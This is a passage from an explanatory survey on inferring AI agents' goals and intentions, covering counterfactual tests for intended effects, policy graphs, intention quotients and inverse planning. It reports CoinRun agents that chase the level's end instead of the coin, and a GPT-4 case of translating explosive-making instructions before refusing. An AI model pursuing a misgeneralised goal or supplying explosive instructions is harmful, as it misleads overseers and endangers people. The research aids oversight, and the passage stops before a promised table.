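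Christopher Boorse objected that this is too permissive. He imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine gas, but inhales the gas and passes out before he can repair it. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is surely not what the break is for. A common reply is that the "because" must involve some process of selection, and no process selected the broken hose over an intact one because it released gas. A stated objective usually does have a history of selection, because a designer picked it, a planning program generated it, or training reinforced it. The investigator can look for that history in design notes, planning logs or training records.

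Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not do it for that reason. Perhaps the manager wants punctual trucks and knows that a clear aisle helps, but typed in the rule because a fire inspector was due on Tuesday. Both reasons fit the rule, but Davidson held that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action.

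However, a desire can also cause an action in the wrong way. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. The desire caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. The manager could likewise be so anxious about late trucks that his finger slips and he types 18:00 instead of 19:00. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. Some later philosophers have suggested that the reason must guide the action, so that the action would have been suitably different in different circumstances. If 17:00 had been the better deadline for the trucks, a manager acting for that reason would have typed 17:00, whereas a slip of the finger would still have produced 18:00. An investigator can therefore look for evidence that the action would have changed with the circumstances,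 although this doesn't settle every puzzle about causation by reasons.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguishes desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from *motivated desires*, which we arrive at through reasons. Piper illustrates this in *Nagel's Internalism* with a student who takes the entrance test for law school. Her earlier desire to go to law school, together with her beliefs about how to get in, explains why she took the test. Once we know these, saying that she wanted to take it adds nothing. Stated objectives work much the same way. It is true that the robot keeps the aisle clear because that is one of its objectives, but G and B explain why it does so.

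Nagel went further and argued that the explanation need not end in a desire at all. One could object that the student's reasoning must start from something she wants, if only her own future happiness. Nagel replied that if the prospect of future happiness moves someone to act, we can say that she desires it. But this desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of her being moved, and we have no grounds for thinking that it helped cause her action. Piper agrees, and argues that even if motivated desires are real mental events with effects of their own, earlier deliberation must still have produced them when there is no unmotivated desire.

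Machines seem to differ from Nagel's picture on this last point. An objective stored in a robot's memory affects what the robot does, even after the reason for the objective has disappeared. So the investigator can ignore the objective when explaining why it was adopted, but not when predicting what the robot will do. Nagel's argument also implies that the search for a higher-level goal may end in a judgement. For example, the manager may have entered the rule about the aisle only because he believed the safety code required it.

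### Trivial and vague explanations

Two kinds of bad explanation easily pass the first four tests. The first is the conjunction of all the objectives. Let G be "aisle A is clear, and the battery is above 40%, and the round is finished by 18:00". The three objectives guarantee G because together they are G. None of them is idle, because G fails if any one of them does. G is consistent if the objectives are, and each objective makes G more likely. Every consistent list of objectives has a worthless explanation of this kind.

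The second is the vague goal, such as "do well", which would explain the opposite objectives just as easily.

The remedies are parsimony and predictive accuracy. Parsimony means preferring explanations that account for more in fewer words. A good goal is shorter than the list it explains, and the difference in length grows as the list does. If the goal of keeping trucks punctual explains 25 of the manager's 30 rules, it covers most of the list in a few words, whereas the conjunction of all 30 rules is as long as the list. The length of an explanation should include any facts the investigator has assumed, but it needn't include facts already in the manual.

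Predictive accuracy means preferring goals that lead us to expect what we find. To see how the two remedies work together, suppose the manager could have written any of 1,000 different lists, and the investigator initially considers three types of explanation equally likely.

- Conjunctions. There is one for each possible list, so the one that matches the actual list gets 1/1,000 of the credit for its type. It predicts the list with certainty, so its score is 1/1,000 × 1 = 1/1,000.
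- The vague goal. It gets all the credit for its type, but it fits every list equally well and so gives the actual one a probability of only 1/1,000. Its score is 1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000.
- Ordinary practical goals. Say there are ten of these, including punctual trucks, and each would lead to one of 20 lists. If the actual list is among the 20 for punctual trucks, the score is 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200.

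The goal of punctual trucks therefore scores five times as high as either of the others. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally. A conjunction scores low because it is one of many equally arbitrary explanations, and a vague goal scores low because it predicts very little.

The investigator can set one objective aside and try to predict it from the candidate goal and the facts. If the trucks leave at 18:30 and loading takes 25 minutes, the robot should have a deadline of 18:05 or a little earlier, and it does. If the goal were instead to give the night guard an easy shift, and he started at 22:00, the robot would not need to finish before then. A candidate goal that only joins the other two objectives together predicts nothing about the third.

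Predicting an agent's effects from a candidate goal is harder than predicting its stated objectives, because agents often fail. For example, a beginner at chess may lose every game. The hypothesis that she wants to lose then predicts every result correctly, while the hypothesis that she wants to win predicts every result incorrectly unless it also accounts for her skill.

### Testing goals on behaviour with policy graphs

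The tests so far apply to written objectives. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) offer a way to test a guess about an agent's goals against its behaviour, without access to its program or reward function. They watch the agent many times and describe each situation with a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding. Then they count how often each situation occurs, how often the agent takes each action in it, and how often each new situation follows. The result is a *policy graph*, a map of situations linked by the agent's actions and their probabilities.

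The observer then supplies a guess, which they call a *desire*: a set of situations S_d and the action a_d that the agent would want to perform in them. For a cleaning robot, one desire might be to dock with its charger when it is beside the charger with a low battery. The agent's *intention* in a situation s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire from there:

I_d(s) = the sum, over all paths from s to a situation in S_d, of P(path) × P(a_d | last situation on the path)

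If a robot carrying a pallet has a 90% chance of reaching the dock and an 80% chance of unloading once there, with no second attempts, its intention to unload is 0.72. The calculation works backwards from the situations in which the agent can fulfil the desire and drops contributions that become negligible.

The observer also chooses a *commitment threshold* C, and ascribes an intention to the agent only when I_d(s) is at least C. Two measures show how good the guess is. The first is how much of the time the agent has an ascribed intention, which indicates how much of its behaviour the guess explains. The second is how often the agent fulfils an intention after the observer ascribes it, which indicates how reliable the explanations are. With a low threshold and enough desires, an observer can always give a reason for what the agent is doing, but the reason will sometimes be wrong. A vague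 goal has the same problem, except that here the observer can measure the loss of reliability.

They tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a simple computer game in which two agents run a kitchen. An agent has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving hatch. The agents score only when they deliver the soup. The observers guessed that the agents wanted to put an onion in an empty pot, to add onions to a pot already in use, and to serve soup. The training did not directly reward the first two. Each graph came from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

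With C at 0.5, the best result came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a layout called Random 0, where the partner must pass ingredients over a counter. It had an ascribed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it 91% of the time. In a cramped layout called Simple, one agent cooked and the other served. When the servers had an ascribed intention, they nearly always did what the graph predicted, but they had one only about 15% of the time because they seemed idle for most of the game.

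An agent that chose its actions at random also seemed reliable, because it occasionally reached a position from which almost any sequence of moves would fulfill a desire. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in such positions in the Simple layout. Reliability alone can therefore mislead an investigator, who also needs to measure how often the agent is in these positions.

The graph can also show why a particular action made sense. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, count an action as furthering a desire if it raises the expected value of I_d, or if it is a gamble that might raise it, like buying a lottery ticket. In one of their examples, an agent stood in front of a finished pot, holding a dish. Its intention to serve was only 0.505, which is surprisingly low for an agent about to pick up soup. The reason was its partner, a program trained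 to imitate human players. The partner was near the dishes and often picked one up, then could not cook until it got rid of it. The first agent had learned to give up serving about half the time and let its partner do it. Filling the dish still raised the first agent's expected chance of serving by 0.08.

Stretches of behaviour with no ascribed intention are worth investigating next. In one game examined by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, an agent had no ascribed intention for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent was waiting for its partner, who took a long time to pass a dish over the counter. Later in the same game, the agent held soup beside the serving hatch but kept interacting with an onion on the counter. This situation had never occurred in the games used to build the graph. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter free of onions.

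The main weakness of these measures, as the waiting agent shows, is that they combine what an agent wants with what it can do. In Random 0, the partner cannot reach the pots or the hatch, so its measured intention to cook or serve is zero however much it might want to do either. The sensible response is to test another candidate goal, such as putting onions on the counter.

The results also depend on how the observer describes situations. In a small example with a traffic light, a description that combined green and yellow scored better on a standard measure of how predictable the agent's actions were, even though the agent could earn a reward only at green. The method so far covers only desires to do or reach something. Two of the warehouse robot's three objectives, the clear aisle and the charged battery, involve keeping things as they are and would need an extension that Gimenez-Abalos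 and colleagues have not yet built.

A more serious problem is that neither measure checks the causal condition. Suppose an investigator guesses that the warehouse robot's goal is to drive over the soft patch of floor by the dock. The robot does this on every round, so the intention would be close to 1 from almost anywhere in the building, and both measures would be nearly perfect. They would be just as good if the robot would readily take another route that spared the floor. To find out whether it would, the investigator would have to change what the route leads to.

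## Separating intended effects from side effects

Suppose the warehouse robot drags stray pallets out of aisle A every afternoon. This lets the trucks leave on time and wears down the floor. The two effects always occur together, so watching the robot for longer won't show which one it intends. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends from causes. Someone who knows everything an action causes still doesn't know which effects the agent intended. For example, a person who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets a coffee, but also loses the coin and uses some water and electricity.

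The remedy is to change what the action leads to and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to take it. This tests the causal condition that Wright expressed with the word "because". Ward and colleagues developed a detailed version in three steps: for a single outcome, for several outcomes together, and for outcomes that depend partly on chance.

### A single outcome

An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it too. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it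 would happen.

To apply the test to the robot, suppose clearing the aisle lowers its utility by 2 units and on-time trucks raise it by 10. If the robot rests instead, the trucks leave late.

| What happens whatever the robot does | Value of resting | Value of clearing the aisle, as things are |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 |
| The trucks leave on time | 10 | 8 |
| The floor wears down | 0 | 8 |

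If the trucks were certain to leave on time, resting would be at least as good as clearing, so the robot intended the trucks to leave on time. Guaranteeing the floor wear would not make resting more attractive, so the floor wear was a side effect.

The means to an intended end also pass the test. If the pallets were going to reach the dock anyway, the trucks would leave on time and resting would again yield 10. The robot therefore also intended to get the pallets to the dock.

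An agent may also fail to get what it intended. Ward and colleagues imagine a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies, but the surgeon did not intend the death. Death was already certain without surgery, so guaranteeing it would not make withholding surgery any better.

In law, someone has *direct intent* when they act in order to bring about an effect, and *indirect intent* when the effect is an almost certain side effect of what they directly intend. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance may not want anyone to die, but he indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. So classifying an effect as a side effect helps to explain the action but doesn't settle whether the agent is to blame for the effect.

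### Several reasons at once

The single-outcome test fails when an agent has several reasons to act and any one of them would be enough. Suppose a clear aisle also lets the warehouse pass a fire inspection, which is worth 5 to the robot. Clearing now yields 10 + 5 − 2 = 13. If the trucks were certain to leave on time, resting would yield only 10, and if the warehouse were certain to pass the inspection, resting would yield only 5. Both are less than 13, so the test would classify both outcomes as side effects, leaving the robot with no reason to clear the aisle.

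Guaranteeing both outcomes together solves this, because resting then yields 15. In the second version of the test, an agent intended an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action just as good. The set must be minimal, meaning no smaller set within it would be enough.

Without the minimality requirement, every side effect would count as intended. Guaranteeing the trucks, the inspection and the floor wear also makes resting worth 15. Removing the floor wear from this set doesn't change that value, but removing either of the others brings it below 13.

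### Outcomes that depend on chance

In a version of the example without the inspection, loads are so light on half of all days that the trucks leave on time whatever the robot does. The robot cannot tell in advance which days these are. Clearing still yields 8 every day, while resting yields 10 on light days and 0 on heavy ones, an average of 5. Guaranteeing that the trucks leave on time on heavy days raises the average for resting to 10. Extending the guarantee to light days adds nothing, because the trucks would leave on time anyway.

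The third version therefore requires the set of circumstances to be minimal as well. The robot intentionally caused the trucks to leave on time on heavy days. On light days it cleared the aisle and the trucks left on time, but it did not intentionally cause this.

Ward and colleagues state the full definition using a causal influence model. A *setting* is one way for all the chance factors in the model to turn out. Let π be the agent's actual policy and π̂ a policy that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally caused outcomes O in a given setting if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a choice W of settings for each variable, such that

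E_π [ ΣU ] ≤ E_π̂ [ ΣU (Y_π | W) ]

The settings chosen for the outcomes in O must include the given one. The left side is the expected total utility of the actual policy. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative if the variables in Y took the values they would have under π in the settings W, and the values they would have under π̂ in all other settings. No smaller choice of Y or W may satisfy the inequality. For punctual trucks on heavy days, the inequality is 8 ≤ 10, which is true. For floor wear on heavy days, it is 8 ≤ 5, which is false, because the robot still gets the benefit of the light days if it rests.

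The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues show why this matters with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so.

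They also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. So an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it can't influence, even if it wants that outcome.

### What the causal diagram can rule out

An investigator can often rule out that an effect was intended before calculating anything. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path from its decision to its utility that passes through the outcome. In the warehouse, the floor wear was a side effect if no path leads from it to the robot's utility.

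Ward and colleagues prove that this criterion is *sound*, meaning that every intended outcome lies on such a path. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome would be the same under either policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing it leaves the agent no better off. In both cases, the minimality condition removes the outcome from Y because it is unnecessary.

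The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended. The proof uses a case in which each variable on the path takes the value of the one before it, so the agent's utility depends entirely on the outcome. However, the outcome may still be a side effect in a particular case. Suppose that floor repairs reduce the robot's utility by 1. There is now a path from the floor to the robot's utility. Clearing the aisle yields 7, while resting with the wear guaranteed would yield −1, so the robot still did not intend to wear down the floor.

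The same two-part path is the criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Everitt and colleagues had introduced earlier. An agent has such an incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing only its decision's effect on that variable would change its expected utility. In the repair example, the robot has this incentive for the state of the floor, because it would get 8 instead of 7 if it could clear the aisle and leave the floor as it would be if it rested. Controlling the floor's state would therefore be useful to the robot, even though, by the test for intention, wearing the floor down was not part of its reason for acting.

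### How the answer depends on the model

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an earlier definition of intention, which Ward and colleagues built on. It first defines which variables an agent intends to affect, using nearly the same comparison of utilities as Ward and colleagues. It then defines the value the agent intends a variable to take as the best one the agent considers possible. For example, a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends the patient to survive.

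Ward and colleagues object to the older definition because the best outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and gets utility whenever the user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make this happen. By the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to keep watching only when the user has fallen asleep, even though ordinary watching is the reason for its recommendations. The newer definition avoids this problem because it applies to outcomes in particular settings.

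Both definitions compare the agent's choice with a *reference set* of alternatives, and the answer can change with the set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He values the pay at 5. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which he values at 3, and the other would please his parents, which he values at 2. The effort of either job subtracts 1. He takes the job that would impress his girlfriend, for a total value of 7.

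If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be as good only if he got both anyway. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because that job pays the same and would give him 9 if she were going to be impressed anyway.

An investigator should therefore state the alternative to the action, as Winikoff's contrastive explanations do. Suppose the robot could have taken a detour around the soft patch of floor, raising the effort of clearing the aisle from 2 units to 4. It cleared the aisle, rather than resting, to get the trucks out on time. It drove over the soft patch, rather than taking the detour, to save 2 units of effort, and getting the trucks out on time was not a reason for that choice.

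Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him, but if a single variable covers both, that person intended the death. They suggest using the single variable for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

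Merging variables can also make an intended outcome look like a side effect. A student studies to get good grades, worth 10 to her, and the job that the grades lead to, also worth 10. Studying itself is worth −1 to her, so the total is 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades are therefore a minimal set by themselves. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth just 10, so the job is not enough by itself and counts as a side effect, even though she seems to intend both.

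Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give the student. If she were guaranteed both that feeling and the job, not studying would be worth 20. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so under the definition she now intends both. The definition by Ward and colleagues has the same minimality condition and would need the same repair. A sign of this problem is that the definition classifies an effect the agent clearly values as a side effect because one of its causes is also valuable in itself.

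### When the agent's utility is unknown

The calculations so far require the agent's utility, which is often just what an investigator is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome in the actual world and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They represent the agent by a *policy oracle* Γ, a rule that gives the policy the agent would adopt in each version of the world. If M is the world as it is, the agent behaviourally intends the outcome when

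Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y_π fixed in W)

for minimal Y and W. For example, if the robot stops clearing the aisle once the trucks are certain to leave on time, it intended them to leave on time.

This version gives the same answers as the original under two assumptions. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises its expected utility in every altered version of the world. Second, it must depart from the alternative policy only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility, which settles ties in favour of the alternative policy. Without this second assumption, a robot that wanted punctual trucks might keep clearing the aisle even when the trucks were certain to be on time, if clearing it had no downside.

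Real agents satisfy these assumptions only approximately, and under the behavioural test, anything that reacts to the change can count as having an intention. Suppose the investigator guarantees floor wear by sanding the floor. The dust covers the robot's sensors, and the robot stops clearing the aisle. If the test is taken literally, this result means the robot had been clearing the aisle in order to wear down the floor.

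The behavioural version of the test for intention builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. The test identifies which effects a system adapts to, while the definition only establishes whether it adapts to its effects at all. Kenton and colleagues also distinguish changes made before the agent settles on a policy, when it can take them into account, from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. A mouse that learns only from earlier trials cannot respond to cheese that someone moves during a single trial. To test whether the mouse was after the cheese, the experimenter has to leave the cheese in its new place for enough trials that the mouse can learn where it is.

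A trained system with a frozen policy may also behave differently when it detects that the trucks have already left, but it could be following a rule it has always followed. Strictly, its policy has not changed. In practice, investigators usually treat a suitable change in behaviour as enough.

### Blocking an effect instead

Preventing an outcome is often easier than guaranteeing it. Compagno proposes *interference*, in which the investigator blocks an effect and sees whether the agent stops acting. If athletes barred from competitions still train just as often, this is evidence that they were not training to win medals. The holiday test for the robot, on a day with no trucks, uses the same idea.

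When values are additive and the agent would miss out on them by doing nothing, blocking an effect gives the same answer as guaranteeing it. If the trucks cannot leave on time, clearing the aisle yields −2, so the robot is better off resting. If the floor cannot wear down, clearing still yields 8.

Compagno's method compares a suspected end with three kinds of effect that could be mistaken for it. In his example, the investigator thinks people practise sport to be fit.

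- They may really want something that fitness leads to, such as a longer life. The investigator can block this further effect without affecting their fitness, and should see no change if the guess is right.
- They may want an effect on a separate branch, such as medals. The investigator can block that in the same way.
- They may want something on the way to fitness, such as losing weight. Preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness, so the investigator has to block fitness and leave weight loss alone. Compagno suggests a diet without protein. If people carry on with their sport, they were not doing it to be fit.

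In the warehouse, the last method would mean cancelling the trucks while letting pallets reach the dock as usual. If the robot keeps clearing the aisle, its goal may only ever have been to get the pallets to the dock.

An agent with several reasons to act may carry on when one of them is blocked. This is the weak point of Compagno's test, which treats undiminished activity as evidence that the blocked effect was not one of the agent's reasons. Suppose investigators block only the effect on the trucks for the robot that values both punctual trucks and passing the inspection. Clearing the aisle is still worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot carries on, even though the trucks were its main reason. Investigators therefore need to block effects in combination, just as they need to guarantee them in combination.

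He also points out that data on people who do and don't enter competitions can sometimes replace an experiment, as long as the analysis adjusts for factors like age, which affects both how much people train and whether they win.

### The intention quotient

A different approach is to measure how close an agent came to doing everything it could to bring an event about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do this for agents in Markov decision processes, with accidents involving autonomous vehicles in mind. For a state s, let P_π be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. The *intention quotient* is

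ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The denominator is the *scope of agency*, the difference that the agent could make. If the robot's policy gets the trucks out on time with probability 0.90, the best policy with 0.95 and the worst with 0.15, the scope of agency is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and the quotient is (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.80, or about 0.94. The score for a whole sequence of states is an average of the quotients that gives more weight to states in which the agent could make more difference.

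They tested this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. They required a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. If the scope was high enough, a quotient of 0.75 or more was evidence that the car intended the collision, and 0.25 or less was evidence that it did not. The car had a quotient of 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18 because by then it could do little to change the outcome, so these values did not support a conclusion either way.

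They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intent. A second car in the same situation ended with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intent. A third car's quotient was 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was still inconclusive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same measures and thresholds.

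The quotient has a serious weakness as a test for side effects, because they can score as high as intended effects. If clearing the aisle always wears down the floor as much as anything else the robot could do, the robot's quotient for floor wear is 1, whether it wants a worn floor or just wants the trucks to leave. A car that cares only about arriving quickly could also score high for collisions. Varying the scenario helps only if the suspected goal and the other possible goals would lead to different behaviour in some scenarios. A low quotient is more informative, because an agent that passes up easy chances to cause an effect is probably not trying to cause it.

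Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because it leaves out the agent's beliefs. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment and access to the agent's policy.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test to agents in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Experiments published in 2022 had shown that agents trained on this version learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of such an agent, so that it was practically guaranteed to get the coin, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, the agent's reason for running to the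 end.

Other agents had trained with coins in many different places. These agents no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of them, so by the test they had intended to get the coin. The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart in the standard game, where an agent that runs to the end also collects the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin because they considered this infeasible, so the coin could still have been one of several reasons for what the first kind of agent did.

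Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that made an outcome certain. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. It recommended the aspirin after the user added that an ambulance was on its way. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

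In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, GPT-4 kept hinting, so it had not been trying to get the user to say "apple". GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the conversation towards monkeys first, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

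The test gave an odd result in the last case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused when the user already knew how.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was for until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In the second case, they think GPT-4 may have instructed the user intentionally. That would not show that it wanted the user to know how to make explosives, since it may only have wanted to do as the user asked.

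Under both explanations, the added sentence changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. An investigator could check for this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the mention alone explains the refusal.

These results are only illustrative. Ward and colleagues present individual conversations without reporting how often GPT-4 gave each kind of answer, and they count any difference in meaning as a change of policy. Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a language model's answer, so a proper study would need many runs and some neutral edits for comparison. The results are also weak evidence about newer models, which have long since overtaken GPT-4.

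### Running the test

The test depends on the investigator and the agent having the same causal model. They may not have had the same one in the C-4 case, since GPT-4 may not have known what it was translating. Similarly, if the warehouse robot believes that the trucks load from aisle B, guaranteeing their departure will not affect what it does in aisle A, whatever its goal is. It helps to establish which effects the agent expects its action to have before testing which of them it intends.

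The investigator must also be able to change one effect without changing the others. A standby crew that clears the aisle whenever the robot doesn't would guarantee a clear aisle and a successful inspection as well as punctual trucks. Moving the trucks to another dock might isolate punctuality better. The number of combinations is also a problem, since ten effects can form 1,023 sets. Testing effects singly and in pairs takes only 55 trials, but it misses reasons that matter only in groups of three or more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the calculation to be manageable in practice because few outcomes usually matter to an agent.

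Lastly, the agent has to notice the change and be able to act on it. A robot that keeps clearing the aisle after the trucks have moved may want a clear aisle for its own sake, or it may not know that the trucks have moved. The investigator can check by telling it, through the same channel, something that should change its behaviour, such as that its charger has moved. If it still goes to the charger's old location, its persistence in aisle A is not evidence of anything it wants.

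## Inferring a goal or reward function from observed behaviour

The tests for intention involve changing what an action leads to and watching how the agent responds. Often this is impossible, and the investigator has only a record of what the agent did. The record can still be evidence for one goal over another, because agents with different goals tend to behave differently. The usual procedure has five steps.

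1. Choose a space of goals. It may be a short list of destinations or every reward function of a certain form. The procedure can never find a goal outside this space.
2. Choose a *rationality assumption*, the assumed link between what the agent wants and what it does, including how often it errs.
3. For each goal, compute how probable the observed behaviour would be if the agent had that goal.
4. Update the probability of each goal. By Bayes' rule, P(goal | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal), where P(goal) is the *prior*, the goal's probability before the observations.
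5. Predict new behaviour, weighting each goal's prediction by the goal's probability, and check the result.

How much a successful check proves depends on where the new behaviour comes from. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people choose routes and daily activities. They argue that further journeys by the same population on the same roads test only a model's predictions, while a different road network tests whether the model transfers. To find out whether a model has recovered what travellers want, researchers need an intervention, such as a toll or a closed road, or data from a source whose true preferences they know. They find little evidence of either kind in transport research.

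### Left or right

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a junction where left leads to the dock and right leads to the night guard's post. Goal 1 is to get the trucks out on time, and goal 2 is to help the guard. Going left is worth 2 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2. Going right is worth 0 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2.

The most common rationality assumption is that the probability of an agent choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost never picks a worse option.

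| | Probability of going left, β = 1 | Probability of going left, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 (trucks) | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Goal 2 (guard) | 0.27 | 0.45 |

If both goals are equally likely at first and β = 1, one left turn gives goal 1 a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. A second left turn raises it to 0.91. After the first turn, the investigator should expect another left turn with probability 0.77 × 0.88 + 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.74.

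With β = 0.2, one left turn gives goal 1 a probability of only 0.57, because a robot this erratic would often turn left even if it had a different goal. The probability reaches 0.91 after about eight left turns in a row.

Setting β too high is also dangerous, because a single mistake by the robot can then decide which goal is inferred. Suppose the robot turns left once and right once. With β = 1, goal 1 ends up with a probability of 0.35. With β = 10, the same two turns favour goal 2 by about 22,000 to 1, since a right turn would be a worse mistake under goal 1 than a left turn under goal 2.

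The formula also has two interpretations. Psychologists and computer scientists often treat the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists derive the same choice probabilities from an agent that never errs but responds to things the observer cannot see. On that reading, the robot turned right for a reason hidden from the observer, perhaps because a pallet was blocking the way left.

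### Comparing the costs of plans

If the possible goals are a short list of definite outcomes, and a program can plan for each, the simplest method is to compare plan costs. Researchers call this *plan recognition*. Early systems needed a library of the plans people might follow. Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) replaced the library with an ordinary planning program and kept a goal only if one of the lowest-cost plans for it fitted the observations. Their *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) added a probability for each goal.

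For each goal, the planner runs twice. It finds the cost c₊ of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cost c₋ of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Then

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c₋ − c₊)))

Suppose the lowest-cost route to the dock costs 10 if the robot turns left at the junction and 12 if it doesn't. For the guard's post, the costs are 11 and 10. With β = 1, the formula gives likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.27, the same as in the table, so goal 1 (the dock) again gets a probability of 0.77. The more that avoiding the observed action would raise the cost of reaching a goal, the more the action supports that goal.

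The method needs no training data, but it works poorly when the agent fails. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that it assumes the agent can always still achieve its goal. If the robot runs out of battery on the way to the dock, no plan that includes running out can reach the dock, so the formula rules out the dock as the goal.

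### Inverse planning and human judgements

*Inverse planning* computes the probability of each step the agent takes under each possible goal, using a full model of how an agent with that goal would plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people infer goals. They used Markov decision processes in which every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent chooses its moves by the exp(β × value) rule.

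In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The experimenters described the dot as an intelligent alien and paused the film at various points to ask where it was heading. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. If the wall was solid, an alien going round it was equally likely to be heading for A or B. If a gap offered a shorter way to B, people who saw the alien go round the wall thought B much less likely, because the alien had not taken the shorter route.

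In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements.

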